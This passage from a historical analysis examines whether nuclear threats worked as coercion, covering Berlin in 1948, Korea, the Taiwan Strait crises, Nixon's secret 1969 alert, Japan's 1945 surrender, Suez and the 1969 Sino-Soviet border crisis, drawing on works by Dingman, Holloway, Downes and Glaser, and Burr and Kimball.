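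Fear of war may have contributed indirectly to this outcome by discouraging the Soviets from cutting off all trade with the western sectors. They still let in food, coal and other goods from their own zone. In October 1948 American intelligence officers estimated that East-West trade met the vast majority of those sectors' needs. The historian William Stivers, whom Avey quotes, thinks the airlift would have failed if Moscow had sealed the city off completely, and that the Americans might then have turned to force. But Moscow also had economic reasons to allow the trade, and could not have stopped all of it.

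### Why a limited challenge looked safe

Avey argues that Stalin blockaded Berlin before he had a bomb because waiting would give the Western powers more time to build a West German state. Stalin could also keep the challenge small enough that the United States would gain little by answering it with atomic weapons. American planners needed those weapons mainly to counter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, so Soviet leaders avoided any sign that one was coming.

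The Soviets started with minor harassment in the spring of 1948, which let them see how the Americans reacted. They then put pressure on Berlin, which was surrounded by their own zone, so they did not have to cross Western territory and had an obvious place to stop. Soviet forces in Germany did not prepare for a campaign. When the airlift succeeded, Stalin accepted a political defeat.

Soviet leaders clearly worried about the American bomb in general, but Avey acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that they considered a nuclear response when they made their decisions about Berlin. A simpler explanation is that Stalin misjudged his opponents. Miller reports that Soviet intelligence repeatedly assured Stalin that the Western powers would abandon Berlin under pressure. That could explain why he began the blockade without much fear of the bomb. It doesn't explain as well why he backed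 down in 1949, when he knew they were staying and he still had stronger measures available.

### Was the deployment a bluff?

The B-29s sent to Britain could not carry atomic bombs, so any threat to drop them from these aircraft was a bluff, but the United States never said that the aircraft could carry them. Holloway calls the deployment the most overt use of the bomb to support foreign policy in these years, and interprets it as a signal that the United States would defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary. That broader threat was not empty, because American war plans depended on atomic bombing and the 509th group had aircraft that could carry it out. Truman's distaste for the bomb leaves some doubt about what he would have done, but he never ruled out using it as a last resort.

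A threat to use atomic bombs just to lift the blockade would almost certainly have been a bluff. Wellerstein's account gives no hint that Truman considered using them for this, and Truman's military advisers thought even a truck convoy was too dangerous. Stalin could therefore avoid the danger of atomic attack without lifting the blockade, as long as he did not start a war. Officials in Washington still concluded that sending the B-29s had worked. In July 1950, early in the Korean War, Truman sent B-29s to Britain again and to Guam, this time aircraft that could carry atomic bombs.

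## American threats in Asia: Korea, the Taiwan Strait and Vietnam, 1950–1969

Truman sent B-29s to Guam in the summer of 1950 as part of his response to the Korean War, which began on June 25 when North Korea invaded the South. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb ten months earlier, ending the global American monopoly, but the United States still had a monopoly over North Korea and China. Dingman (1988), in *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War*, puts the American stockpile at nearly three hundred bombs and the number of aircraft able to deliver them at more than 260. Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way missions.

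### Korea, 1950–1951

On the first evening of the war, Truman asked General Vandenberg whether American aircraft could destroy the Soviet bases near Korea. Vandenberg said they could, but only with atomic bombs, and Truman ordered plans for an atomic attack in case the Soviet Union entered the war. Truman was more cautious about making threats. When the CIA director suggested asking the United Nations to approve using the bomb, Truman declined. He preferred to move bombers and let other governments draw their own conclusions, as he had during the Berlin blockade.

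By the end of July, North Korean forces had driven the American and South Korean defenders into a small area around the port of Pusan, and the CIA was reporting a Chinese buildup opposite Taiwan. Truman then approved sending ten B-29s to Guam with all the parts of their atomic bombs except the fissile cores, which stayed in the United States. Washington did not tell Beijing why the aircraft were going. The news leaked to *The New York Times* within hours, and Dingman thinks Secretary of State Dean Acheson was probably responsible. One of the bombers crashed after takeoff in California, and newspapers speculated that it had carried a nuclear weapon.

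It is not clear that anyone in Beijing or Moscow took this as a warning. China did not invade Taiwan, but in August some of its best units were already in the northeast preparing for war in Korea. The bombers had returned to the United States before Chinese troops crossed the Yalu River into Korea that autumn.

China entered the war because UN forces had driven deep into North Korea and were approaching its border. If it stayed out, it would lose a communist neighbor and have an American army next to Manchuria, its main industrial region. According to Holloway, Chinese leaders who opposed entering the war feared that the United States would use atomic weapons to avoid defeat, while supporters answered that China's alliance with the Soviet Union would deter the Americans. Stalin reassured Mao that the Americans were not ready for a big war. The Soviet Union had very few bombs, but the alliance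 could still deter an atomic attack on China because American leaders worried that such an attack would bring the Soviet Union into the war.

In late November the Chinese routed the UN forces. Truman told reporters on November 30 that the United States would take whatever steps were necessary and had always actively considered using the atomic bomb. He added that the commander in the field, who was then Douglas MacArthur, would be in charge of the weapons. MacArthur had little patience with limits on the war. The White House quickly issued a clarification, but the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, was alarmed enough to fly to Washington, where talks began on December 4.

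The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended telling Attlee that the United States had "no intention" of using the bomb in Korea unless it had to cover an evacuation or prevent a major military disaster. Chinese leaders could follow much of this in the newspapers, and would have learned that Truman was thinking about the bomb and that his closest ally would try to stop him from using it. Downes and Glaser exclude Truman's remark from their list of nuclear compellent threats because it did not specify what China had to do to avoid an attack.

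When another official called the bomb America's "political ace" in January 1951, Acheson replied that it was a political liability. He said that threatening to use it would "frighten our allies to death" but would not worry the Soviets.

The armed forces also had trouble finding suitable targets for atomic bombs. As Holloway explains, an atomic bomb would have little effect on scattered Chinese and North Korean troops, and it could kill UN soldiers fighting them at close quarters. Manchuria and Chinese cities offered better targets, but attacking them would widen the war. Both Truman and his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, worried that the Soviet Union might respond by bombing Japan. MacArthur had suggested in July 1950 that atomic bombs could cut off any Chinese army that entered North Korea. By January 1951, however, he refused even to consider a proposal to move the weapons forward to protect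 a retreat.

Truman's most serious nuclear deployment came in April 1951. He told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that enemy aircraft were parked wingtip to wingtip in Manchuria, that Soviet submarines had gathered at Vladivostok, and that Moscow might be about to strike UN forces in Korea and cut them off from Japan. The commission handed nine complete atomic bombs to the Air Force, and B-29s took them to Guam. These bombs were the first nuclear weapons the United States had sent abroad since 1945. The intelligence reports that Dingman examined were less alarming than Truman's account of them. Dingman also finds a domestic motive, since Truman was about to dismiss MacArthur and sending the bombs helped him win the support of the Joint Chiefs.

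Again the threat itself was vague. In a speech on April 11, Truman said that the communists would be "foolhardy" to widen the war, but he did not mention the bombers. In May his government sent an envoy, Charles Burton Marshall, to Hong Kong to speak to people who could reach Chinese leaders. Marshall, who did not know that there were atomic bombs on Guam, hinted that the United States could set China's development back by decades.

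China launched its largest ground offensive of the war later in April and another in May. Both failed, and Dingman thinks those defeats are much more likely than the bombers to explain why China went on the defensive. The bombers went home in late June, just before a Soviet diplomat's speech at the United Nations opened the way to armistice talks. The speech surprised Truman and his advisers. The deployment may have helped to deter air attacks from outside Korea, the danger Truman had warned about, but nobody has shown that Moscow or Beijing intended to make such attacks.

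### Did nuclear threats produce the 1953 armistice?

The Korean armistice talks lasted two years, largely because the two sides disagreed about prisoners who did not want to go home. Eisenhower took office in January 1953, and both sides signed an armistice on July 27. In January 1956 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told *Life* magazine that he had given Beijing an "unmistakable warning" that the United States would use nuclear weapons if the talks did not progress. He thought it a "pretty fair inference" that the warning had worked.

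Dulles was referring to his conversations with the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, in New Delhi on May 21 and 22, 1953. According to the American record, he told Nehru that if the talks failed, the United States would probably make a stronger military effort, which might extend the area of the conflict. He did not mention nuclear weapons. When Nehru brought up the danger again the next day, Dulles made no comment. His main aim was to win Indian support for an American proposal on the prisoners. A week later the American ambassador in Moscow told Molotov that failure would create a situation the United States most earnestly hoped to avoid. The State Department had instructed the ambassador to avoid anything that sounded like an ultimatum.

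Eisenhower later made a stronger claim than Dulles had. At a White House meeting in February 1965, he told President Lyndon Johnson that he had warned China, through Nehru, that he would use nuclear weapons (Burr and Kimball 2015). State Department officials searched their files and found nothing that supported the claim in such specific terms, though they did find messages to Nehru and Molotov that a reader could conceivably have taken that way. Dulles had noted that he assumed Nehru would pass his words on, but Burr and Kimball do not establish that either Nehru or Molotov did.

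Eisenhower was willing to consider using the bomb. In February 1953 he told the National Security Council that the United States should think about using tactical atomic weapons in Korea. In late April he suggested letting Chinese intelligence piece together hints of a nuclear deployment, so that a foreign officer would believe he had "pierced the screen" around American intentions. He thought this would impress the enemy without unduly alarming the allies or the American public. Dingman found no sign that anyone dropped the hints. On May 20 the council approved contingency plans that included nuclear strikes on China, but the plans required a year of preparation. The Joint Chiefs had turned down a request from the UN commander in Korea to send atomic weapons back across the Pacific.

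Historians disagree about how far the Eisenhower administration went in threatening to use nuclear weapons in Korea in 1953. Holloway writes that it dropped hints and deployed nuclear weapons to Guam. Dingman, using the military's records, finds that Eisenhower approved an overseas deployment in June but that the armed forces had not carried it out by the time the fighting stopped. Downes and Glaser side with Dingman and record no nuclear threat in 1953.

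The order of events also counts against Dulles's account. Stalin died on March 5. Two weeks later the new Soviet leaders decided to end the war and wrote to Mao and to Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader. On March 30 Beijing accepted, with qualifications, that prisoners should not have to go home against their will. This main concession came more than seven weeks before Dulles met Nehru. Holloway, using Russian records that were closed when Dingman wrote, calls Stalin's death the key event in ending the war.

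Dulles's words could at most have hastened the final bargaining in June. A broader fear of Eisenhower, a former general who had promised to end the war and had a growing arsenal, is harder to rule out. Even without a message from New Delhi, Chinese leaders could infer that he might use the bomb. But they had fought for more than two years under a similar danger, and the change in Moscow explains the timing better.

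### The Taiwan Strait, 1954–1955 and 1958

After losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, the Nationalists moved their government to Taiwan and kept several small islands close to the mainland, including Jinmen (then usually called Quemoy) and Mazu (Matsu). On September 3, 1954, Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen. The United States signed a defense treaty with the Nationalists in December, but the treaty left it unclear whether American forces would fight for the smaller islands.

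In January 1955 Chinese troops captured Yijiangshan, an island farther north. The Nationalists then gave up the nearby Dachen islands, which the US Navy helped evacuate. Congress meanwhile authorized Eisenhower to use force to defend Taiwan and any related positions he judged necessary.

In March, Dulles said the United States was prepared to use tactical atomic weapons in a war over the strait. When a reporter asked Eisenhower about this on March 16, he said he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets, "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". This was far more direct than anything Dulles had told Nehru.

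On April 23, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, said at a conference of Asian and African governments in Bandung, Indonesia, that China did not want a war with the United States, and he offered to negotiate. The shelling died down. Talks between ambassadors began in Geneva in August, and China released eleven American airmen it had held since the Korean War. But it kept the islands it had gained and refused to give up its claim to Taiwan or the right to use force.

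Eisenhower later counted this as a success for nuclear threats. Zhou's offer came only five weeks after Eisenhower's remark, but China was also trying to look peaceful to the governments at Bandung, some of which were urging restraint. It is also unclear how much China gave up. It had no navy capable of invading Taiwan, and it may not have planned to take Jinmen then.

China began shelling Jinmen again on August 23, 1958, firing tens of thousands of shells on the first day. Eisenhower sent a large fleet, and American warships escorted Nationalist supply convoys most of the way to the island. The United States also supplied the garrison with howitzers that could fire nuclear shells. On September 4 Dulles announced that the president would use American forces to protect Jinmen and Mazu if he judged it necessary to defend Taiwan, but did not mention nuclear weapons. In private, American commanders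 expected to need nuclear weapons against Chinese airfields if the fighting spread, but Eisenhower wanted to begin with conventional weapons and reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself.

Zhou proposed new talks two days after Dulles spoke. In October China suspended the bombardment, then resumed it on odd-numbered days only, an arrangement that lasted in some form until 1979. The Nationalists kept Jinmen. The convoys had made it difficult to starve out the garrison, and Mao came to see an advantage in leaving the Nationalists there, since the island tied Taiwan to the mainland. China therefore had reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons to stop short of an invasion.

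Downes and Glaser code both crises as deterrence. The United States threatened to act if China attacked Taiwan or the islands needed for Taiwan's defense, so China could comply by not attacking. Washington also wanted the shelling to stop, and a threat to bomb China unless it stopped would have been compellent, but Eisenhower and Dulles tied their warnings to a larger attack. A successful deterrent threat would therefore have left China shelling, negotiating and claiming Taiwan, which is roughly what happened. But the outcome would have been the same if China had never intended to invade, so neither crisis is strong evidence that nuclear deterrence worked.

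### China's decision to build the bomb

Mao had dismissed the atomic bomb as a "paper tiger" in 1946. On January 15, 1955, during the first strait crisis, he and other senior leaders met with scientists and decided to start a nuclear weapons program. In April 1956 he told the party leadership that China needed the bomb if it did not want others to bully it. Like Stalin, he belittled the weapon in public while committing scarce resources to getting one.

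China decided to build a bomb two months before Eisenhower compared atomic weapons to bullets, so his remark cannot have caused the decision. But American pressure had been building for much longer. China had fought the United States in Korea, where Truman and then Eisenhower had talked about the bomb. In January 1954 Dulles announced that the United States would rely on massive retaliation against communist aggression, and at the end of the year the United States committed itself to defending Taiwan. Chinese leaders had also depended on the Soviet Union to deter an American nuclear attack, and a bomb of their own would reduce that dependence.

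Other factors also influenced the timing of China's decision to build a bomb. Prospectors had found uranium in southern China in 1954, and the Soviet Union was becoming more willing to help. It promised in 1957 to supply a sample bomb, but broke the promise in 1959 as relations worsened. Mao also wanted the bomb for China's standing as a great power, and he might well have sought it without any American threats. But the threats gave his government a pressing reason to start while China was still very poor. China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964, ending the American nuclear monopoly over the country the United States had threatened most often.

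### Nixon's deadline for Hanoi

Richard Nixon was Eisenhower's vice president in 1953, and he believed that Eisenhower's nuclear threats had ended the Korean War. When he became president in January 1969, more than half a million American troops were fighting in Vietnam, and peace talks in Paris had stalled. He wanted North Vietnam to withdraw its troops from the South as the Americans left. His approach became known as the "madman theory", the idea that opponents will make concessions to a leader who seems reckless enough to do something extreme. In remarks to a Pentagon official in 1972, which Burr and Kimball published, national security adviser Henry Kissinger said Nixon would "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think he might be crazy and might go much further.

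The first plans were for feints. In February 1969 Pentagon staff suggested a real or pretended "technical escalation", in which experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would visit the Far East while diplomats hinted at new weapons. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, said he was more impressed by the disadvantages, and Kissinger asked for something less conspicuous. In the spring the Navy practiced laying mines in the Philippines and the Gulf of Tonkin to make Hanoi expect it to mine Haiphong harbor. Two Senate investigators noticed the mines and became suspicious, but the exercises had no visible effect on the North Vietnamese.

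In July Nixon set a deadline. Downes and Glaser say he made the threat in a letter to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese president, but the letter he sent was conciliatory and contained no deadline. In the letter, which appears with Ho's reply in Nixon and Ho (1969), *Letters of the President and President Ho Chi Minh*, Nixon wrote of a just peace and said that delay could only increase the dangers.

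Nixon sent the threat separately, by word of mouth, through Jean Sainteny, a former French official who knew the North Vietnamese leaders. According to Sainteny's notes, in a translation by the White House (1969), he was to tell Hanoi's representatives in Paris that Nixon would have to take "measures of great consequence and force" if the talks had produced no valid solution by November 1. He was also to say that releasing a few prisoners would not be enough, that Nixon wanted steps that showed the war was about to end, and that Nixon would "resort to any means necessary" if diplomacy failed. On August 4 Kissinger repeated the deadline to Xuan Thuy, the chief North Vietnamese negotiator.

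Ho answered on August 25 that the United States should stop its aggression and withdraw its troops, and that his people would fight to the end. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger called the reply "very tough, almost insolent". He thought its one use was to help justify whatever the United States did in November.

By then his staff were planning a short, severe campaign of bombing and mining, known as Duck Hook. A planning paper of September 13 included two nuclear options. One was to close three mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos with "clean" nuclear weapons, presumably ones that would produce little fallout. The other was to cut the two railways from China. But Nixon was worried about the antiwar demonstrations planned for October 15 and mid-November, and Laird warned him that a similar plan from the Joint Chiefs would probably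 not be decisive and that the United States might lose more than a hundred aircraft in five days. Nixon canceled the attack in October and ordered a nuclear alert instead.

### The secret alert of October 1969

The alert, which the Pentagon called a readiness test, lasted from October 13 to October 30. Strategic Air Command stopped training flights so that more bombers could stand ready on the ground, and other forces cut their radio traffic. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) reports that the Navy moved ships in the Atlantic, the Mediterranean, the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan, and kept as many missile submarines at sea as it could. An American destroyer shadowed a Soviet merchant ship heading for Haiphong. From October 27, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew in circles over eastern Alaska.

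Nixon hoped that this would worry Soviet leaders enough to make them press Hanoi for concessions. But he also wanted to hide it from the American public and the allies, so the forces had to do things that Soviet intelligence would notice and almost nobody else would. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the commanders that their actions should be discernible to the Soviets without being threatening. The general alert level, DEFCON, did not change. An order held in the National Security Archive kept the stand-down going until American intelligence saw that the Soviets had noticed it. A week into the alert, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Laird's staff were still asking whether Moscow or Hanoi had noticed anything.

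The alert was so discreet that it looked like a bluff. A government preparing for nuclear war would normally do much more, including steps it could not hide. Soviet forces noticed the American ships in the Gulf of Aden, but the CIA reported on October 27 that it had seen no acute Soviet concern and no sign of the alert in Soviet or Chinese news media or diplomacy.

A Soviet analyst who did take the alert seriously would still have had to guess what the United States wanted. Kissinger had pressed the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, for help over Vietnam. During their meeting on September 27, Nixon telephoned by arrangement to say that the train had left the station. But Washington never told Moscow that the bombers and ships were part of the same message, or what the Soviets could do to end the alert.

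American commanders did not know the operation's purpose either. Wheeler himself complained to Laird on November 6 that its success was hard to measure because its objectives were unknown. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reports that State Department historians could not determine the alert's purpose, even with full access to the classified record. Their two explanations were that Nixon wanted to apply pressure over Vietnam, or that he wanted to deter the nuclear strike Moscow was then threatening against China over a border dispute.

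Vietnam is the better supported explanation for the alert. On October 17 Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Kissinger was sending signals around the world to "jar" the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. A planning paper for the alert also called for actions to convince Moscow that the United States was getting ready for any eventuality around November 1, the date Nixon had given Hanoi. But Soviet leaders had not seen these papers and were in a crisis with China, so they could easily have connected the alert with that crisis instead.

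That confusion made the alert risky as well as ineffective. The Pentagon had already scheduled a worldwide exercise in which commanders would practice sending orders to use nuclear weapons. Intelligence officials feared that the Soviets would intercept those messages while real bombers were standing ready, and Laird limited the exercise to Washington. Commanders also did not always do what the White House intended. In what *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (Sagan and Suri, 2003) calls "the worst of all worlds", officers resisted or ignored some orders and carried out others more vigorously than they needed to.

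Wheeler records in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* that Kissinger told Laird on October 18 there might be "a little payoff". Burr and Kimball find no payoff in Soviet policy toward Vietnam or in Hanoi's position at the Paris talks. The November 1 deadline passed without an attack, which would make any later deadline harder for Hanoi to believe. Two days later Nixon asked Americans for patience in a televised speech and published his exchange of letters with Ho.

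### Keeping threats quiet

China and North Vietnam were far weaker than the United States, but they cared more about the territory in dispute, so a threat would have had to be very convincing to change their minds. In Korea, China was fighting to keep an American army away from its border, and it regarded Taiwan as part of its country. North Vietnam wanted to reunify Vietnam and had already endured years of American bombing.

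American presidents repeatedly weakened their nuclear threats to avoid alarming allies and voters. Truman had to reassure Attlee within days of mentioning the bomb. Eisenhower looked for a hint that Chinese intelligence would discover and his allies would not, and Nixon tried to frighten Moscow without letting American voters find out. The warnings over Taiwan were clearer, partly because the United States was asking China only to hold back and could say so in public. In Korea and Vietnam, the United States never openly told an opponent to make a particular concession or face nuclear attack. Those two cases therefore show how hard it was for a president to make such a threat, but they leave uncertain how Beijing or Hanoi would have responded to one.

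## Cases counted as successes: Japan in 1945, Suez in 1956 and China in 1969

The United States made nuclear threats against Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union made them against Britain and France in November 1956 and against China in 1969. Each threat was tied to a demand, and the target soon did roughly what the threatening government wanted. These are among the best cases for the view that one-sided nuclear threats work. Sechser and Fuhrmann reexamined ten reputed successes, including the 1969 crisis, and according to Perkovich found that none was "unequivocal". Downes and Glaser credit the threats to Japan and China with a real effect, but not the one over Suez.

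### Japan, August 1945

On July 26, 1945, the Allies called on Japan in the Potsdam Declaration to surrender unconditionally or face "prompt and utter destruction". They did not say how they would destroy it. Japanese leaders did not know the atomic bomb existed and could reasonably expect more of the firebombing already burning their cities. The nuclear threat came on August 6, after a single bomb had killed at least 70,000 people in Hiroshima. Truman warned Japan's leaders that if they still refused the Allied terms, they could expect "a rain of ruin from the air".

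The Japanese cabinet believed Truman. Downes and Glaser cite the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, who found that by the next day most ministers knew the Americans might drop many more atomic bombs unless Japan surrendered. But the ministers could not agree to surrender, even after a second bomb killed another 35,000 people in Nagasaki on August 9. They accepted the terms only after Emperor Hirohito, who had no authority to overrule them, personally intervened, and Japan surrendered on August 15.

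The Soviet Union invaded Manchuria on the same day as the Nagasaki bombing, and historians still dispute whether the invasion or the atomic bombings did more to persuade the emperor to surrender. Hasegawa stresses the Soviet invasion, while Richard Frank stresses the bomb. Downes and Glaser doubt that anyone can settle the question, but they think the bombings played at least a significant part.

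If the bomb did matter, Japan's surrender was by far the largest concession that any nuclear threat has won, which makes it an awkward case for skeptics. The threat was also unusual because Truman began to carry it out three days after he made it, so the prospect of a third and fourth bomb may have persuaded Hirohito. Japanese leaders could not know how few bombs the United States had.

Truman also had advantages that no later president has had. He had just used the weapon on a city, so nobody in Tokyo could doubt that he would use it again. The two countries had been fighting a total war for more than three and a half years, the alternative was an invasion that would have meant heavy casualties, and there was no nuclear taboo yet. Downes and Glaser think the threat was also more effective because the Japanese had made all their earlier decisions about the war without knowing that they might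 face such a weapon.

### Suez, November 1956

In 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in late October to reverse the decision and drive him from power. Soviet leaders were busy crushing an uprising in Hungary and at first stayed out of the Suez conflict. On November 5, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to the three attackers and demanded that they stop.

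Bulganin asked Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, where Britain would be if it were "attacked by stronger states, possessing all types of modern destructive weapons", and gave "rocket weapons" as an example. In *Letter from Nikolai Bulganin to Guy Mollet on the Suez Crisis* (Bulganin, 1956), he told the French prime minister that the Soviet Union was ready to use every modern form of destructive weaponry to halt the intervention. The French text, reproduced by the educational site Akadem, accuses France and Britain of starting the war by using Israel ("utilisant Israël"). Bulganin's letter to the Israelis made the same demand but contained no nuclear threat.

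Britain and France accepted a ceasefire the next day, and their troops had left by the end of December. The timing is the main reason anyone counts the threat as a success.

When the Soviet Union threatened Britain and France during the Suez crisis in 1956, only France could not respond with a nuclear threat of its own. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table posted by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, lists 15 nuclear weapons for Britain that year and 426 for the Soviet Union. Britain and France were also allied with the United States, which had more than 4,600.

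The Soviet Union had hundreds of weapons but could not yet hit the countries it was threatening. Downes and Glaser add that historians with access to Soviet records have confirmed that the threat was a bluff. It was not very plausible even at the time, because Moscow had much less at stake in Egypt than the attackers did and had sat out the first week of the war. On the day he sent the letters, Bulganin also proposed to Eisenhower, in his *Message from Nicolas Bulganin to Dwight D. Eisenhower on the Suez Crisis* (1956), that their two countries act together to stop the attack, by military means if necessary. Washington refused. The proposal suggests that Moscow was not about to fire rockets at London on its own. Eden and his colleagues do not seem to have been greatly worried.

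They were much more worried about money. Eisenhower opposed the attack, and people who held pounds began selling them as it went on. The Bank of England had to spend its dollar reserves to keep the exchange rate fixed, and Britain would soon need a loan from the United States or from the International Monetary Fund, where Washington had great influence. The Americans would not help while the fighting continued. France was less exposed, but it was fighting in a joint operation under a British commander and could not easily go on alone.

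American pressure also explains what happened after the ceasefire. Britain tried to keep its troops in Egypt as a bargaining chip, and the United States kept withholding help until early December, when Britain committed to withdrawing them. The IMF approved the money within days. Bulganin's letters might conceivably explain the ceasefire on November 6, but they cannot explain why the British held out for another month and then left. According to Downes and Glaser, scholars almost unanimously attribute the decision to stop the assault to American economic pressure. France would therefore almost certainly have complied without any letter from Moscow. The American pressure was also gradual, the kind that Schelling thought suited to compellence.

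### China, 1969: the threats that failed

By 1969 the Soviet Union and China, once allies, were enemies with a long disputed border. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) describes how they fought over small, uninhabited islands in the Ussuri River. Chinese leaders regarded the 1860 treaty that set the boundary there as one of several "unequal treaties" Russia had forced on a weak China. On March 2, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on one of the islands, Zhenbao, and killed about thirty men. Mao meant this as a warning against further Soviet provocations, but Soviet leaders feared it was the start of something larger. On March 15 the two sides fought over the island for nine hours. The Soviets used at least fifty tanks and armored carriers and fired about 10,000 artillery rounds.

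China had tested its first bomb in 1964, so the Soviet Union had only a near-monopoly. The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, and a Soviet first strike might well have destroyed them all. Most Soviet military specialists did not expect China to be able to strike back with nuclear weapons. In November 1968, Mao told an Australian communist that China, "in a sense, is still a non-nuclear power" and would have to fight any war with conventional weapons.

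China had a very large army, with about 59 divisions near the border against 27 to 34 Soviet ones. The Soviet divisions were much better equipped, but leaders in Moscow dreaded an invasion by millions of Chinese. Chinese leaders encouraged this fear by saying they would answer a nuclear strike with a "people's war" on the ground, so that the Soviet Union would win the first day and then face years of fighting.

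Moscow wanted China to resume border talks that had collapsed in 1964. It asked repeatedly in the spring of 1969, while Soviet newspapers and Mandarin radio broadcasts described what Soviet rockets could do. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao on March 21, the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. In April, Beijing answered a formal proposal by telling Moscow to "please calm down a little and do not get excited". In May it agreed to negotiate, but only if the Soviets first admitted that the border treaties were unequal. The Soviets had refused to do so in 1964 because they feared it would weaken their legal claim if the talks broke down.

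In June the Soviet Union moved bomber units to Mongolia and Siberia, where they practiced attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities. This had no effect on Beijing. On July 11, four marshals Mao had asked to study the situation reported that the Soviets were unlikely to start a major war in the foreseeable future, and later that month Mao turned down a proposal for high-level meetings. Downes and Glaser think Mao did not believe the border mattered enough to Moscow. Soviet officials had also undercut their threats by publicly denying them and calling reports that they were preparing an attack "an absurd fabrication".

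### The August soundings and China's return to talks

Chinese leaders became much more alarmed in August. On August 13, Soviet troops with tanks and helicopters killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, the western region where China tested its bombs. That month, Soviet officials were also asking foreigners how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Over the summer they approached communist parties in Australia, Finland and Italy, as well as Eastern European allies and the United States.

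*The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001) reproduces the American record of one of these conversations. On August 18 Boris Davydov, a KGB officer under diplomatic cover, had lunch in Washington with William Stearman, a Vietnam expert at the State Department. Davydov asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The State Department treated the question as a curiosity and put the chance of an attack below 50 percent. Kissinger disagreed, writing in the margin of a memo that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly".

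On August 27 the CIA director, Richard Helms, told reporters about the Soviet soundings in Eastern Europe, but left out the one in Washington. The same day, Chinese leaders put Premier Zhou Enlai in charge of a group to prepare the evacuation of the big cities. The next day they ordered a mobilization in the border regions. Gerson argues that the soundings were convincing, unlike the broadcasts, because a government is unlikely to discuss such a plan with others unless it is prepared to carry it out. Beijing probably concluded that the danger was real because the Americans took the soundings seriously enough to publicize them.

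In early September Kosygin, in Hanoi for Ho Chi Minh's funeral, asked the Vietnamese to pass the Chinese a request for a meeting. Mao agreed after several days' thought, and Kosygin and Zhou met at Beijing airport on September 11. Zhou said the Soviets must know how limited China's nuclear weapons were, and warned that if they attacked the nuclear sites, China would consider itself at war and fight to the end. On October 7 Beijing agreed to formal negotiations and dropped its condition about unequal treaties. The talks opened on October 20.

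It is unclear whether the Soviets would have attacked. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet official who later defected, wrote that the defense minister had argued for a massive nuclear strike, but Gerson finds no evidence that the leadership seriously considered one. The threat may have been as much of a bluff as Bulganin's, but in 1969, unlike in 1956, Soviet forces could have carried it out.

### How much China conceded

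China agreed only to attend the talks and drop a precondition, and it gave up no islands. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), the two countries took more than a decade to reach a conclusive settlement, and Downes and Glaser note that Moscow made most of the concessions in the talks that followed.

Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore call the case a "feeble" success at best. Downes and Glaser reply that Moscow made its threats to get China to the table, succeeded, and then stopped. They are right to count this as a success, because the threats could not have failed to win something Moscow never used them to demand. But getting a government to negotiate is much easier than forcing it to hand over territory. In the first section's calculation, *C*, the cost of complying, was very small, so even a modest reduction in the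 danger of attack would have made compliance worthwhile.

The reduction may have been very modest, because Chinese leaders became more frightened after the airport meeting. They reviewed the minutes and saw that Kosygin had never ruled out a nuclear strike. They also learned that no senior official had met him when he flew home, and took this to mean he did not speak for his government. On September 16 Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet nuclear weapons were aimed at China's nuclear facilities. Mao and his defense minister, Lin Biao, decided the negotiations were a cover for a surprise attack. They expected it on October 1, China's national day, and when nothing happened they expected it on the eve of the talks.

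Mao and most of the leadership left Beijing in mid-October. On October 18 Lin ordered China's missile forces to prepare for launch without Mao's prior approval. It is the only time China has put its nuclear weapons on full alert, and the order included a type of missile not yet in service. The Soviet Union had made its threat credible but had given China very little assurance, and the frightened Chinese government responded by putting its few missiles on alert.

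The political scientist Hyun-Binn Cho offers another explanation for China's return to talks, involving the United States. Nixon was trying to improve relations with China and sent word through Romania, and some of Mao's advisers thought talks with Moscow would help bring Washington closer. Downes and Glaser object that Cho has no direct evidence from Mao or his inner circle, and that the Chinese notes of the key meeting with the Romanians do not mention Nixon's message.

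Zhou may also have been ready to compromise before the August soundings. An American cable of August 5, collected by Burr, relays a Pakistani official's account of a recent conversation in which Zhou seemed willing to make some concessions on the border. The account is second-hand, and it also describes Zhou as worried about a Soviet attack, so it doesn't show whether he would have been flexible without that fear. State Department analysts suspected in June that Beijing was exaggerating the danger partly to unite the country after the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution. That could explain the slogans and the air-raid shelters, but not a secret missile alert or Mao's departure from the capital. The Soviet threat probably hastened China's return to talks, although the killing of 38 soldiers in Xinjiang two weeks before Helms spoke makes it hard to say how much of the fear was specifically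 nuclear.

### What the failed threats lacked

Neither Soviet superiority over China nor the Soviet demand changed between June and August 1969. Beijing changed its mind when it got better evidence that Moscow might attack. Japan had the best evidence possible, because the United States had already dropped atomic bombs on it. American leaders never gave China or North Vietnam comparable evidence.

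Chinese leaders also knew what the Soviets wanted, because Moscow had requested talks in writing in March and had repeated the request since. Nixon's alert, which began a week after China gave in, came with no such clear demand.

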